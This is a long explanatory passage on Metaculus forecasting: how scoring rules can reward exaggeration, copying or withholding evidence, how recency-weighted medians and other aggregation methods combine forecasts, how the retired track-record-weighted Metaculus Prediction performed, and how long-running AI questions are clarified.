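Sempere and Lawsen measured this with simulated tournaments. In one, a forecaster who knew the true distribution for each of five numeric questions competed with 30 others under Metaculus's scoring rule. She finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when she was honest, not much more than the 9.7% expected by chance. Distorting her forecast on one question raised this to 16.2%, and distorting two raised it to 17.3%. In tournaments with about ten questions or more, she gained much less from distorting a single forecast.

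But more questions didn't always solve the problem. In a simulation with 100 participants and 30 questions, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some less accurate forecasters did so about 15% of the time. The less accurate forecasters' predictions differed more from everyone else's, so their total scores varied more.

In another simulation, with ten yes-or-no questions, the most successful of four groups was skilled forecasters who took their forecast closest to 50% and changed it to 0% or 100% at random. Skilled forecasters who reported their forecasts honestly came last. This result probably doesn't apply to Metaculus, because the simulation appears to have used Brier scores. Under Metaculus's log score, someone who moves from 50% to 99.9% gains 69 points if she is right and loses 621 if she is wrong.

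Metaculus no longer pays cash by rank, so the argument about prizes for the top few now applies mainly to medals and the chance of becoming a Pro. Sempere and Lawsen expected reputation to matter even where the cash prizes were fair, because a forecaster can enter many competitions, take risks in all of them and advertise only the ones she wins.

The older exponential rule also encouraged exaggeration, though it didn't pay by rank. Metaculus based it on Kelly betting, a strategy for making a gambler's money grow as fast as possible in the long run. For each question, the rule multiplied a forecaster's prize by the probability she gave the actual outcome, divided by the median probability. If the median is 50% and she honestly says 60%, her prize is multiplied by 1.2 if the event happens and by 0.8 if it doesn't. If the true chance is 60%, the average multiplier is 1.04. If she says 99% instead,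 the multipliers are 1.98 and 0.02, which average about 1.20. Exaggerating therefore raises her average prize, even though honesty gives her the best average score.

Squaring leaves some of this temptation, but it fades as a forecaster accumulates points. Let S be her total from other questions and x her score on this one. Her prize is roughly proportional to

(S + x)² = S² + 2Sx + x²

An honest forecast gives her the highest average x, but a gamble gives her a higher average x² because squaring turns large losses into large positive numbers. When S is large, the middle term outweighs the last one, so she does better by forecasting honestly.

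For example, suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 60% and her rivals are all at 50%. If she has 100 points from other questions, forecasting 80% instead of 60% raises her expected prize by about 20%. If she has 1,000, it lowers her expected prize by about 2%. At around 205 points, the two forecasts give the same expected prize. Even with 1,000 points, her best forecast is about 61%, so a small incentive to exaggerate remains. Metaculus therefore calls the rule "essentially proper" for tournaments with enough independent questions. The leaders of large tournaments have far more than 205 points. The winning bot in Metaculus's spring 2026 contest finished with 5,442 points from 288 questions.

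Independent questions are harder to find when the subject is AI. Ten questions about ten benchmarks may all depend on whether one company releases its next model in time. If they all resolve the same way, a forecaster is in effect making one bet ten times as large, and she needs about 2,050 points from other questions before forecasting honestly is the better choice. Giving each of the ten a weight of 0.1 brings this back to 205, which is a good reason for Metaculus to reduce the weight of related questions.

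Forecasters who are losing have the most to gain from taking risks. A forecaster at −50 with one question left wins nothing whether she stays there or falls to −500. If her rivals forecast 50% and she believes 60%, forecasting 60% can't lift her total above zero, but forecasting 99% can raise it to +18. A score that low will usually earn less than the $50 minimum, so she would still win nothing. But the minimum also tempts forecasters just short of $50 to take risks, since they too have little to lose.

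### Copying the crowd

The community prediction's average peer score of 12.9 would put it in the site's top ten, so a forecaster can do very well by copying it, without knowing anything about the question. For example, if one rival says 30% and another says 70%, a forecaster who enters 50% gets a peer score of +9 whether or not the event happens. Under the log score, the rivals lose more from their mistakes than they gain from their successes, so the midpoint scores better than their average.

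In 2021 Sempere and Lawsen, one of whom was in the site's top 50, thought that someone could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the median on every question. They also found that at least one forecaster in the top ten had done worse per question than the community prediction. Both claims concern the old points rankings, which rewarded making many forecasts more than the peer leaderboard does.

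Copying could also have won cash in Metaculus's Trade Signal Tournament. Metaculus calculated that a simple bot that copied the median would have come first and taken about 15% of the prize pool. The bot's relative score would have been zero on every question, but most people can't beat the median, and under the exponential rule a score of zero still earned a prize. If the bot's owner had shared it with ten friends, the copies would almost certainly have taken most of the money.

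In November 2021, Metaculus responded by hiding the community prediction at the start of tournament questions. Hiding it until the end would have left the public with no forecast to use. Metaculus also let organisers decide how much of a forecaster's coverage should come from the hidden period. If all of it does, someone who waits to copy the community prediction has zero coverage and wins nothing.

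A smarter bot can enter 50% while the median is hidden and copy the median once it is revealed. Metaculus tested this strategy on data from two past tournaments and found that the bot would have finished in the bottom half if the median had been hidden for 20% to 30% of each question's lifetime.

The current prize formula doesn't include coverage, so someone who copies the community prediction and arrives late now loses only the points she could have earned earlier. Suppose she averages 12.9 points over 50 questions while a strong forecaster averages 20. Her prize would be 42% of the strong forecaster's. If Metaculus hides the community prediction for a quarter of each question's duration, and she loses a quarter of her points as a result, her prize would fall to 23% of the strong forecaster's.

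Hiding the community prediction prevents less copying on questions that run longer. Metaculus hides it for two or three days by default, though the period can last weeks in some tournaments. Three days is a large part of a two-week question but less than 1% of a one-year question. On an AI question that runs for ten years, the hidden period hardly affects copying.

Spot scores taken at the end of the hidden period avoid this problem, although a forecaster can still look up a similar question on Polymarket or Manifold. Metaculus took similar precautions when comparing people with bots. For its *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, it copied 27 questions from a tournament for people into one for bots, and closed the bots' versions before revealing the people's predictions. In spring 2026 it also hid the Pro Forecasters' predictions from the bots.

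### Keeping evidence to yourself

Under the peer score, a forecaster who posts useful evidence can raise her rivals' scores and lower her own, as Alex would have done in the five-day example. Baseline scores don't change when other people improve, though a forecaster's place on the baseline leaderboard can.

One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen that they had commented less over time, especially in tournaments with cash prizes, after realising that "it's better for me not to share". Sempere and Lawsen also found that eight of the ten leading forecasters had commented on 16% or less of the questions they forecast on, while one had commented on 60%. The low figures may partly reflect effort, since writing a good comment takes much longer than moving a slider. But even if everyone starts out willing to share evidence, those who do will tend to fall behind those who only read it, and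 the leaderboard will gradually fill with forecasters who don't share.

A comparative score can even reward lying, because a forecaster gains when her rivals believe something false. Sempere and Lawsen didn't consider this an urgent problem in 2021, but thought it could become one if prizes grew. They pointed to PredictIt, a political betting site, where traders had been reacting to fake polls. After one dubious poll put the singer Kid Rock ahead of a sitting US senator, the price of a bet on her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63. On a forecasting site, other people can challenge a bad argument in the comments, which makes lying harder but doesn't stop forecasters from keeping useful information to themselves.

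Organisers can require forecasters to share information. Few people took part in the first round of a Metaculus tournament on AI progress, and in later rounds the organisers required each participant to post at least three comments. Forecasters can meet such a requirement without revealing their best evidence.

Metaculus also rewards comments, with the annual medals and a weekly list of the six best. The weekly ranking gives 40% of the weight to upvotes, 40% to votes from readers who say the comment changed their mind, and 20% to votes on the key factors it identifies. These rewards give people a reason to share evidence, but comments that change many minds also lose their authors the most peer points. In a tournament with a large cash prize, a medal may not make up for the lost points.

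Sempere and Lawsen suggested paying forecasters partly for the accuracy of the whole group, so that everyone would gain when one person shared something useful. The organiser would have to pay each forecaster directly according to the combined score, because dividing a fixed pool by those scores would make forecasters compete with each other again. With direct payments, the organiser couldn't know the total cost in advance, which makes the idea hard to sell to sponsors.

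## How separate forecasts become the community prediction

Metaculus combines the forecasts on a question without looking at anyone's rank. It gives newer forecasts more weight, and in the data it supplies to programmers, Metaculus labels the result "recency_weighted". The calculation has four steps:

1. Keep only the latest forecast from each person who still has one standing.
2. Number these forecasts from oldest to newest, so that the oldest is 1 and the newest is N.
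3. Give forecast number n a weight proportional to e^√n, where e is about 2.718.
4. Combine the weighted forecasts.

The last step depends on the type of question. For a binary question, Metaculus uses a weighted median. It orders the forecasts from lowest to highest and adds up their weights in that order until the sum reaches half the total. The forecast at that point becomes the community prediction.

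For a multiple-choice question, Metaculus finds the median for each option and then scales the medians to add up to 100%. For example, if three forecasters give options A, B and C the probabilities 60/30/10, 20/50/30 and 30/20/50, the median for each option is 30%. These add up to 90%, so each is scaled to 33.3%. For questions about numbers and dates, Metaculus averages the forecasters' probability curves.

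### Five forecasters

Suppose five people forecast whether a company will release an AI model by December, and an encouraging leak appears after the third forecast.

| Order | Forecast | Weight (e^√n) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (oldest) | 30% | 2.72 | 9.3% |
| 2 | 40% | 4.11 | 14.1% |
| 3 | 35% | 5.65 | 19.3% |
| 4 | 60% | 7.39 | 25.3% |
| 5 (newest) | 70% | 9.36 | 32.0% |

The three lowest forecasts, 30%, 35% and 40%, together hold 42.7% of the weight. Adding the next forecast, 60%, brings the total to 68%, which is more than half, so the community prediction is 60%. With equal weights it would be 40%.

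Now the first forecaster returns and reaffirms her 30%. Her forecast becomes the newest, with 32% of the weight, and the other four each move back one place. The forecasts at 30% and 35% together have 46.1% of the weight, and adding the one at 40% brings the total above half. The community prediction therefore falls from 60% to 40%, even though no one has changed their forecast.

With three forecasts, the weights make no difference, because none of the three has half the total weight and the median is always the middle forecast. With two, the newer forecast would have 60% of the weight and would therefore be the median. But in the example with Alex, Bailey and Cedar, Metaculus gives the midpoint whenever only two people have a current forecast. Either the site doesn't use the weights in that case or the example leaves them out.

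### A crowd of 1,800

The same formula has a much stronger effect on a large crowd:

| Standing forecasts (N) | √N | Newest forecasts that hold about half the weight | Share of the single newest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 32% |
| 100 | 10 | 12 | 5.4% |
| 911 | 30 | 40 | 1.7% |
| 1,800 | 42 | 57 | 1.2% |

If 1,800 people have standing forecasts for the date of an AI milestone, the newest 57 forecasts count as much toward the community prediction as the other 1,743 together. The newest 186 carry 90% of the weight, and the older half carries about 0.0003%.

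Metaculus says that on a question with N forecasters, roughly √N of them have to forecast or update to change the community prediction substantially. This follows from the weights, because the newest forecast has e^(√N − √(N−k)) times the weight of the one k places behind it. For small k, the exponent is close to k/(2√N), so the newest √N forecasts have about 1 − e^(−1/2), or 39%, of the total weight. For 1,800 forecasts, the exact figure is 40%.

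Suppose 42 of the 1,800 forecasters update to much higher probabilities. The others keep 60% of the weight, so the halfway point of the total weight is now five-sixths of the way up their forecasts. The community prediction therefore rises from the middle of the forecasts to about the 83rd percentile of the others' forecasts, which is a large move but still within their range.

A forecast's weight depends on its place in the chronological order, not its age. The newest 57 forecasts may all come from one busy day or, on a neglected question, go back many months, and readers can't tell which from the displayed figure.

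### Why a median, and why newer forecasts count more

Metaculus wanted a figure that responds to big changes in opinion but not much to outliers. A median handles outliers well because a single extreme forecast hardly moves it.

Newer forecasts count more because the people who made the older ones didn't know what has happened since. *Kairosis* (Hassoun, Powell and Mackay, 2024) proposes a more selective way to favor recent forecasts. Forecasts often shift abruptly after news, so the method estimates when the last shift occurred and gives most of the weight to forecasts made after it. The paper reports that this method outperforms standard ones on questions from forecasting tournaments.

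If nothing relevant has happened for a year, a careful forecast made months ago may be as good as a hasty one made today, but Metaculus's formula gives it much less weight. If something important happened an hour ago, forecasts from the first ten people to react carry only 11% of the weight on a question with 1,800 forecasts, so the community prediction barely moves until more people respond.

A forecaster's track record and expertise don't affect the weight of her forecast. An AI researcher with a gold medal and a student on his first day get almost equal weight if they forecast one after the other. This keeps the calculation simple enough to check by hand and lets newcomers' forecasts count before they have built a track record. Metaculus did use track records in a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction, which it has since retired.

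### The geometric mean of odds

Some forecasters would replace the median with the geometric mean of odds. An event with probability p has odds of p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 and 60% is odds of 1.5. To combine N forecasts, one multiplies their odds, takes the Nth root, and converts the result back into a probability.

Take three people who forecast 50%, 60% and 99%. Their odds are 1, 1.5 and 99, which multiply to 148.5. The cube root is 5.3, or a probability of 84%. The table shows what happens if the third person says 99.9% instead:

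| Method | 50%, 60%, 99% | 50%, 60%, 99.9% |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 60% | 60% |
| Ordinary average | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 84.1% | 92.0% |

The geometric mean of odds gives a lot of weight to a move from 99% to 99.9%, because that move cuts the chance of being wrong by a factor of ten. This helps if the forecaster at 99.9% knows something the others don't. But if she is careless, she skews the combined forecast, which is a risk on Metaculus because anyone with an account can forecast.

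In practice, the methods of combining forecasts differ little in accuracy. On about 850 resolved binary Metaculus questions, using recency weights for all three methods, the geometric mean of odds had a Brier score of 0.116, the median 0.121 and the ordinary average 0.122 (lower is better). The choice of weights mattered more than the choice of method, and weighting by recency scored better than not weighting.

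A further refinement, called extremising, pushes the result away from 50%. It makes sense when people hold different pieces of evidence, because each of them would be more confident if they knew what the others know. It improved forecasts on older Metaculus questions, where the community had been too cautious. By the early 2020s most of that excess caution had gone. When the size of the push was set using only the previous 100 questions, extremising gave nearly the same results as the plain median over the next 200. Forecasters who can see the community prediction have already taken in some of what the others know, so their combined forecast needs less of a push.

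### Averaging curves for numbers and dates

For a date question, Metaculus averages the forecasters' probabilities for each date rather than the dates themselves. A newcomer with 1.2% of the weight can therefore change the combined probability that the event happens before 2035 by at most 1.2 percentage points, whether she expects it in 2060 or 2160.

The combined curve is usually wider than most of the curves that go into it. Suppose two forecasters have equal weight. One spreads her probability for AGI evenly from the start of 2028 to the start of 2032, and the other does the same from 2038 to 2042. The middle half of each forecast is two years wide. When the two are averaged, the 25th percentile is 2030 and the 75th is 2040, so the middle half is ten years wide.

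In general, the variance of the combined curve (the usual measure of spread, in squared years) is the sum of two parts:

variance = average of the forecasters' own variances + variance of their mean dates

In the example, the first part is 1.3 and the second is 25, so nearly all of the width comes from disagreement. A wide range on a real question may mean that everyone is unsure or that confident people disagree, and a reader can't tell which from the quartiles alone.

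Averaging the two forecasters' curves at least shows that there are two camps, which averaging their percentiles would hide. Their 25th percentiles are 2029 and 2039, which average 2034, and their 75th percentiles average 2036. The resulting range, 2034 to 2036, is narrow and falls in the middle of a period that both forecasters practically rule out.

With two camps, though, the median can be unstable. If the early camp's share of the weight falls from 51% to 49%, the median jumps from late 2031 to January 2038. Real forecasters' curves overlap, which makes the jump smaller, but the community date for AGI can still move by several years without any forecaster changing their own date by that much.

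### Reading the median and quartiles

Suppose a question about an AI milestone has a median of 2033 and quartiles of 2029 and 2045. The community then gives a 25% chance to each of four periods: before 2029, 2029–2033, 2033–2045, and after 2045, which includes never if the question has an open upper bound. A headline that forecasters "expect" the milestone in 2033 leaves out the 25% chance they give to it taking at least twelve years longer.

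*Metaculus and medians* criticizes the use of medians for questions that ask for a number of deaths, because the median can look reassuring even when a small part of the probability lies on an enormous disaster. An average would reflect that disaster. But a commenter said an average would be silly for the question on when weak AGI will arrive. It would depend heavily on how far past the end of the range forecasters put their remaining probability, which Metaculus doesn't record.

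On a binary question, the quartiles show how much forecasters disagree about the probability. If the community prediction is 40% with quartiles of 30% and 55%, a quarter of the weighted forecasts are below 30% and a quarter are above 55%. This range isn't a margin of error, and it can be narrow simply because forecasters relied on the same source.

### Who is counted

Withdrawn and expired forecasts drop out of the calculation but stay in the history, so the graph for earlier dates doesn't change.

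Bots don't count by default. If a page does include them, Metaculus says so in the sidebar. This isn't because bots are all bad forecasters. de Neufville (2026), in *Tetlock Among the Machines*, reports that AI agents held five of the top ten places in that summer's Metaculus Cup in August, with a bot called laertes in first place. (He works with a company that makes such agents.)

However, adding every bot would probably make the community prediction worse, because a median protects against a few bad forecasts but not against a majority of them. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of bots with a team of ten Pro Forecasters. The ten best bots did almost as well as the Pros, with a head-to-head score of −0.26 points per question, while all 274 bots together scored −12.08.

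The recency weights would also give bots too much influence if their forecasts were counted. A bot can update every hour, so its forecast would nearly always be among the newest. On a question with 1,800 human forecasts, about 60 such bots would permanently hold half the weight. Leaving out bot accounts prevents this, but people can still ask an AI model for a probability and enter it as their own.

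### How many forecasters are enough?

Accuracy improves quickly over the first ten or so forecasters and slowly after that. On 163 binary questions that opened and resolved within a year, the community prediction's Brier score changed as follows as more people joined:

| Forecasters so far | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.236 | 0.232 | 0.197 | 0.193 | 0.179 |

Some of the improvement may come from news, since later forecasters knew more than earlier ones. Comparing different questions at the same stage avoids this problem. Across 626 questions, each doubling of the number of forecasters was associated with a Brier score 0.012 lower, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.026 lower to 0.002 higher, which includes no effect. A forecast based on 12 people therefore still has some value, and one based on 300 isn't much better than one based on 100. These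 questions all ran for a short time, and nobody can yet make the same comparison for AI questions that run for decades.

Giving recent forecasts more weight also reduces how much error a large crowd cancels out. Statisticians measure this by squaring the sum of the weights and dividing by the sum of the squared weights, which gives the equivalent number of equally weighted forecasts. If people's errors were independent, averaging 1,800 forecasts with Metaculus's weights would cancel out about as much error as averaging 164 forecasts equally. Ten forecasts would be equivalent to about 7.

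### A rush of newcomers

Suppose a blogger links to an AI question with 1,800 standing forecasts, and 60 readers add theirs that evening. Those 60 forecasts now hold 51% of the weight. If they are all 80% or higher, the community prediction will be at least 80%, regardless of the other 1,800 forecasts.

This is what Metaculus wants if the 60 are reacting to real news that the others haven't seen, and a weakness if they came because they already share the blogger's view. The community prediction is the same number in both cases, but the question's graph and comments can help distinguish them. If the prediction jumps on a day without any relevant news and drifts back over the next few weeks, the newcomers probably brought a different opinion rather than new information.

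### Copying and rounding

On the short binary questions, the range of forecasts barely narrowed as the crowd grew. The middle half of the forecasts spanned 22 percentage points when there were four forecasters and 21 when there were 32. If people simply copied the existing figure, the range should have narrowed more. The median also kept moving, by an average of 7 points between the 16th forecaster and the 32nd, and the direction of one move didn't predict the next.

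Forecasters do some copying, though. They choose the current median more often than chance would explain, even after accounting for their preference for round numbers. The newest forecast gets the most weight, so a copied forecast gives that weight to old information and makes it slightly harder for the next forecaster with new information to move the median.

Forecasters strongly prefer multiples of five, and because a weighted median normally equals a forecast that someone entered, the community prediction is often a multiple of five too. A single updated forecast can move it from 60% to 65% by shifting the median from one cluster of forecasts to the next. Rounding matters more near the ends of the scale. A forecaster who thinks an AI disaster has a 2% chance and enters 5% has more than doubled her estimate, while rounding 62% to 60% changes it very little.

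### Overall accuracy

The study that Tabarrok quoted appeared in *PNAS* in October 2026. Dickerson, Shinitzky and colleagues at Tel Aviv University analysed 1,014,122 forecasts from four platforms, including Metaculus. According to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские ученые попробовали ответить на вопрос* (2026), the forecasts were already well calibrated after the first quarter of a question's lifetime. They later became more accurate mainly because forecasters got better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't.

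The platforms overestimated the chances of events involving technology, war and international relations, and underestimated those involving elections. The technology result seems to conflict with the view of the head of the Forecasting Research Institute that forecasters have underestimated progress in AI. Both could be right, since technology includes much besides AI, and the study combines Metaculus with three markets.

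Decker (2026) argues in *Do Prediction Markets Create Information?* that calibration is a poor test, because a forecaster can pass it by giving every event the same probability. It is harder to get a good Brier score this way, because lower scores are better and saying 50% every time earns 0.25. The community prediction scored 0.127 over all questions and times in *Exploring Metaculus Community Predictions*, about half of that. On AI questions, it scored 0.207 in *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record*, a much smaller improvement over always saying 50%.

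## Weighting forecasters by their track record

From June 2017 to November 2024, Metaculus calculated a second combined forecast, the Metaculus Prediction. It gave more weight to people who had forecast well in the past, and then adjusted the result. Atanasov and his co-authors had weighted and adjusted stated probabilities in a similar way in the experiment where those probabilities beat a prediction market.

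The site hid the Metaculus Prediction for each question until the question closed, according to the FAQ. Published figures for open AI questions therefore normally came from the community prediction, regardless of which of the two predictions was more accurate.

### How it worked

Metaculus describes the Metaculus Prediction as a model that calibrated and weighted each user, ideally producing a better forecast than the best individual could. The company kept the exact formula private, but staff have described its main parts.

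The model gave more weight to forecasters with higher reputation scores. Each forecaster's reputation started at −0.5. Whenever a question resolved, Metaculus compared her points with everyone else's, on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 10, and averaged the result into her reputation.

It also corrected for each person's habitual errors. For example, if events that a forecaster gave a 90% chance had happened only 75% of the time, a model of this kind could treat her next 90% forecast as 75%.

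The reputation score used the old Metaculus points, so someone who joined a question late usually lost reputation, even if her forecast was excellent. The weights therefore partly measured how early people forecast.

### Pushing the result away from 50%

The last step was extremising, which means moving the combined forecast away from 50%. This makes sense when forecasters hold different pieces of evidence. Suppose two people each think there is a 50% chance that a company will release an AI model this year. One then learns that the company has rented more computers, and the other learns that it has booked a launch venue. If each piece of news doubles the odds of a release, both forecasters go from 50% to 67%, and so does their average. But someone who knew both facts, and considered them independent, would double the odds twice, to 4 to 1, or 80%.

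A common way to recover that missing confidence is to raise the combined odds to a power d:

new odds = (combined odds)^d

Here the combined odds are 2 to 1, so d = 2 gives 4 to 1, the correct answer. But if both people had heard the same news, 67% would already be right, and extremising would make the forecast overconfident. The best value of d depends on how much the forecasters' information overlaps. Nobody can observe this overlap directly, so people estimate d from past questions.

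The next table shows weighting combined with extremising. Three people forecast 80%, 60% and 40%. The first has a strong record, so her forecast counts three times as much as each of the others. The example uses the geometric mean of odds, which may differ from Metaculus's own formula.

| Method | Combined forecast | Brier score if Yes | Brier score if No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
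| Geometric mean, equal weights | 61% | 0.15 | 0.38 |
| Geometric mean, weighted by record | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| The same, extremised with d = 1.5 | 78% | 0.05 | 0.60 |

Both adjustments help if the answer is Yes and hurt if it is No, so it takes many questions to find out whether they improve accuracy.

Most Metaculus questions resolve as No, so 50% may not be the right point to push away from. MetaculR, a software package for analysing the site's data, lets users choose another point and gives a figure of 36%, based on about 900 questions. With d = 1.5, pushing a combined forecast of 45% away from 50% lowers it to 43%, while pushing it away from 36% raises it to 50%.

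### Was it more accurate?

On most yes-or-no questions the improvement was small. Lower scores are better throughout this table:

| Questions | Community prediction | Metaculus Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Resolved in 2021 | 0.108 | 0.107 |
| All binary questions, as of 2023 | 0.127 | 0.122 |
| 64 binary AI questions | 0.207 | 0.182 |
| 88 AI questions about numbers or dates | 0.096 | 0.103 |

The AI results come from an analysis that Metaculus published in 2023, after a critic described the community prediction's record on AI as close to random. Three staff members looked at every resolved question in four AI categories. The binary questions had 10,497 forecasts from 2,052 people, and the other questions had 13,683 forecasts from 1,114 people.

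For questions about numbers and dates, the staff used the continuous ranked probability score, one of the "global" scores that give credit for being close. It treats a probability curve as a long series of yes-or-no forecasts (will the answer be below 10, below 11, and so on) and averages their Brier scores. Both combined forecasts did much better than 0.172, the score for spreading the probability evenly over the range.

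A Metaculus staff member explained in the comments that the Metaculus Prediction did worse on these questions because, on those with the worst scores, the community's curves were already overconfident and extremising made them more so. The community prediction had a clearer lead under the log score, which punishes overconfidence more heavily. Forecasters also answer questions about when AGI will arrive with curves, so the large improvement on binary AI questions is no reason to think that the Metaculus Prediction gave better dates for AGI.

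Even the improvement on binary questions is uncertain, because 64 questions is a small sample. In a simulation by the staff, a perfectly calibrated community prediction scored worse than 0.207 nearly a quarter of the time. Both combined forecasts covered the same questions, so some of the luck cancels out in a comparison, but the staff tested each forecast only against naive guesses, not against the other. The size of the gap also depends on which questions are included. In the site's narrower "artificial intelligence" category, the scores in March 2023 were 0.168 for the Metaculus Prediction and 0.237 for the community prediction, a gap almost three times as large.

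The questions covered company funding, export bans and the popularity of research fields as well as what AI systems can do. The staff warned that a good record across all of them doesn't guarantee accuracy on any particular one.

### The claim of a 24% improvement

*A framework of prediction technologies*, a blog post based on a summer research project at Stanford, gave a much more impressive figure. It reported that from 2015 to 2021 the Metaculus Prediction had beaten the community median by 24% on binary questions and 9% on continuous ones. A critic couldn't reproduce this and posted Brier scores calculated at different moments in a question's life:

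| When scored | Community, all years | Metaculus Prediction, all years | Community, from July 2018 | Metaculus Prediction, from July 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At resolution | 0.121 | 0.116 | 0.107 | 0.108 |
| At close | 0.123 | 0.116 | 0.105 | 0.113 |
| Over all times | 0.153 | 0.146 | 0.147 | 0.156 |

Over all years, the Metaculus Prediction was 4% to 6% better than the community prediction. The critic preferred the later period because the algorithm didn't exist before June 2017. In that period, the community prediction did better in every comparison. On continuous questions, the Metaculus Prediction was still 3% to 5% better.

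The author replied that she had used another figure, which Metaculus called the postdiction: the forecast that the current algorithm would have made if it could also learn from questions that resolved later. For a question from 2016, for example, it could use what Metaculus learned about a forecaster in 2020. The 24% came from comparing average log scores on 885 binary questions, which were 0.519 for the postdiction and 0.419 for the community (rescaled so that higher is better).

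The critic was right that this description of the Metaculus Prediction is misleading. Nobody reading the site in 2016 could have seen the postdiction, so its lead shows how well an algorithm can do with hindsight.

Extremising may have contributed to the poor results after July 2018. By one of Metaculus's measures, the community's excess caution fell from 22% before 2020 to 4% afterwards, so an adjustment fitted to the cautious years would have pushed later forecasts too far. But the Metaculus Prediction was slightly ahead again on questions resolved in 2021, and the differences are so small that it is hard to say which method was better.

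### Would a few good forecasters do better?

A simpler way to use track records is to keep only the best forecasters. A Metaculus employee tested this on 1,033 binary questions that had at least 50 forecasters each. For each question, he picked the 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 people who had the highest reputations before it opened. He then took the recency-weighted median of their forecasts, the same method Metaculus uses for the whole crowd.

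The selected groups never clearly beat the full crowd, and on questions with at least 100 forecasters they did worse on average. He also compared them with everyone who hadn't been selected. Groups of five always did worse than the rest. Groups of 20 or more reliably did better than the rest on questions with fewer than 200 forecasters, but worse on questions with more. Reputation was still somewhat informative, since randomly picked groups of the same size did much worse than the selected ones.

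Removing the 5 to 30 people with the lowest reputations made the crowd's forecast slightly worse, though he had expected it to help or at least do no harm. This may be because everyone started with a reputation of −0.5, so he was mostly removing newcomers rather than bad forecasters.

The Metaculus Prediction usually did best, although its lead may have been smaller on questions with many forecasters. It could give good forecasters more weight while still using what the others knew.

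The test was somewhat unfair to small groups. It scored forecasts over a question's whole lifetime, and ten people who forecast once and don't return can't respond to news, whereas a crowd of 200 nearly always includes someone who has just updated. A commenter suggested that this might explain the whole result, and the employee agreed that it probably explained a sizable part. Forecasters who are paid and told to keep their forecasts current might do much better. Mannes and colleagues looked at 90 data sets in 2014 and did find that selected groups beat whole crowds, though not by much.

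### Why it is hard to find good weights

Track records are noisy. Suppose two people forecast a series of questions that each have an 80% chance of resolving Yes. One always says 80% and the other always says 70%. After 20 questions, the worse forecaster has the higher total baseline score 37% of the time, because each No lowers the better forecaster's score much more. After 75 questions, the minimum Metaculus normally requires to hire someone as a Pro Forecaster, the worse one is still ahead about 16% of the time. The expected gap between their scores reaches twice its standard error only after about 280 questions.

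Few forecasters can have a record that long on AI. By one count in March 2023, the artificial intelligence category had 199 questions, excluding those in question groups, and only 50 had resolved. The questions were due to resolve an average of 30 years after publication. A model that weights forecasters on AI questions therefore has to rely mostly on how they did on other subjects.

That may be reasonable for a question about next month's leaderboard, where it helps to follow the news and know how often companies miss their deadlines. It is less clear that the same habits help with a question about 2045. Weighted combinations of experts' forecasts tend to be more accurate than simple averages when the weights come from performance on similar tasks, but nobody has such a record for AGI. In 2023, forecasts made five years before the outcome could be scored on only eight Metaculus questions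 of any kind.

Weighting by record can also give too little weight to the best-informed answer to a technical question. An AI researcher who joins the site to answer one question about her own field would count for less than someone with a long record on elections.

Judging forecasters before their questions resolve would avoid the long wait. Metaculus' *The Million Prediction Hackathon Winners* describes several attempts by outsiders to improve on the site's methods, using its complete data. Vasily Artyukhov looked for people whose forecasts were ahead of the community's, on the theory that good forecasters reach a view before everyone else does. This would produce weights for AGI questions within months. But it would also reward people who are good at guessing which way opinion will move, even if it is moving away from the truth.

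Complicated weights are also hard to explain. To check the Metaculus Prediction, someone would have needed the forecasts, each forecaster's history and the model. If the prediction rose from 30% to 36%, a reader would have had trouble telling whether a heavily weighted forecaster had changed her mind or the weights had shifted because an unrelated question had resolved.

### Why Metaculus retired it, and what replaced it

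Metaculus says in its FAQ that it retired the Metaculus Prediction in November 2024, but doesn't say why. Turan mentioned that the 2024 rewrite of the site cut or simplified some less-used features. The Metaculus Prediction may have been one of them, since people couldn't see it while a question was open. Its advantage of 0.001 over a much simpler method would also have been a weak reason to rebuild it.

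Metaculus hasn't publicly replaced it with another forecast weighted by track record. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth*, a more recent description of its methods, calls the community prediction a "time-weighted aggregation of all individual forecasts". The FAQ's introduction still advertises "machine learning-optimized" forecasts, which could mislead readers into thinking the displayed figure favours the best forecasters.

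People can still look up the old Metaculus Prediction in the Aggregation Explorer, a tool for comparing ways of combining forecasts. Metaculus lists four methods for programmers who download its data:

| Method | What it does |
|---|---|
| recency_weighted | Gives newer forecasts more weight (the default) |
| unweighted | Counts every current forecast equally |
| metaculus_prediction | Supplies the retired Metaculus Prediction |
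| single_aggregation | Still in testing, for administrators only |

It's unclear from the list how the last method works or whether it uses track records. The list also doesn't name any of the hackathon methods. One of those, by Peter Wildeford, extremised only certain forecasts and beat the Metaculus Prediction. Another, by Javier Prieto and Sarthak Agrawal, weighted people by their reputation, how recently they had forecast, and how often and how far they changed their forecasts.

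Researchers with special permission can also request data on individual forecasters. They could use it to combine the forecasts that the 30 people with the best records made on an AI question, though they would first have to decide which records to trust.

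## Keeping AI questions usable for years

In April 2021 Metaculus (2021) opened a question on when an AI program would be better than humans at making Metaculus forecasts, and scheduled it to close on the last day of 2299. Metaculus has since annulled it, so none of its 185 forecasters will get a score. A question open for that long has to keep its meaning while the technology changes, and administrators need a source that still exists when they resolve it. Forecasters also have to return to it now and then, or the community prediction will only show what people thought years ago.

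### Clarifying an open question

The later administrators clarify an open question, the more the clarification can hurt the scores of people who have already forecast. Suppose a three-year question asks whether an AI system will reach 90% on some benchmark, and the criteria don't mention human help. A forecaster assumes help is allowed and says 80%. After two years an administrator rules it out, and she drops to 40%. If the question resolves as No, she gets −132 for each of the first two years and +26 for the last, and her baseline score is the average, about −79. If the administrator had ruled out help in the first week, the forecaster would have scored about +25.

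Metaculus considers clarifications most appropriate when a question hasn't been open long or when its criteria contradict each other. Administrators may also fill a gap in the criteria later, if the new detail doesn't change the question's meaning much. Otherwise they may leave the text alone and annul the question if the outcome falls into the gap.

Anyone who notices a problem with a question is supposed to tell the administrators while it is open. If nobody raises the problem until after the question closes, the administrators require stronger evidence for the complaint. This seems sensible, because a forecaster who is about to lose points has a reason to look for ambiguities.

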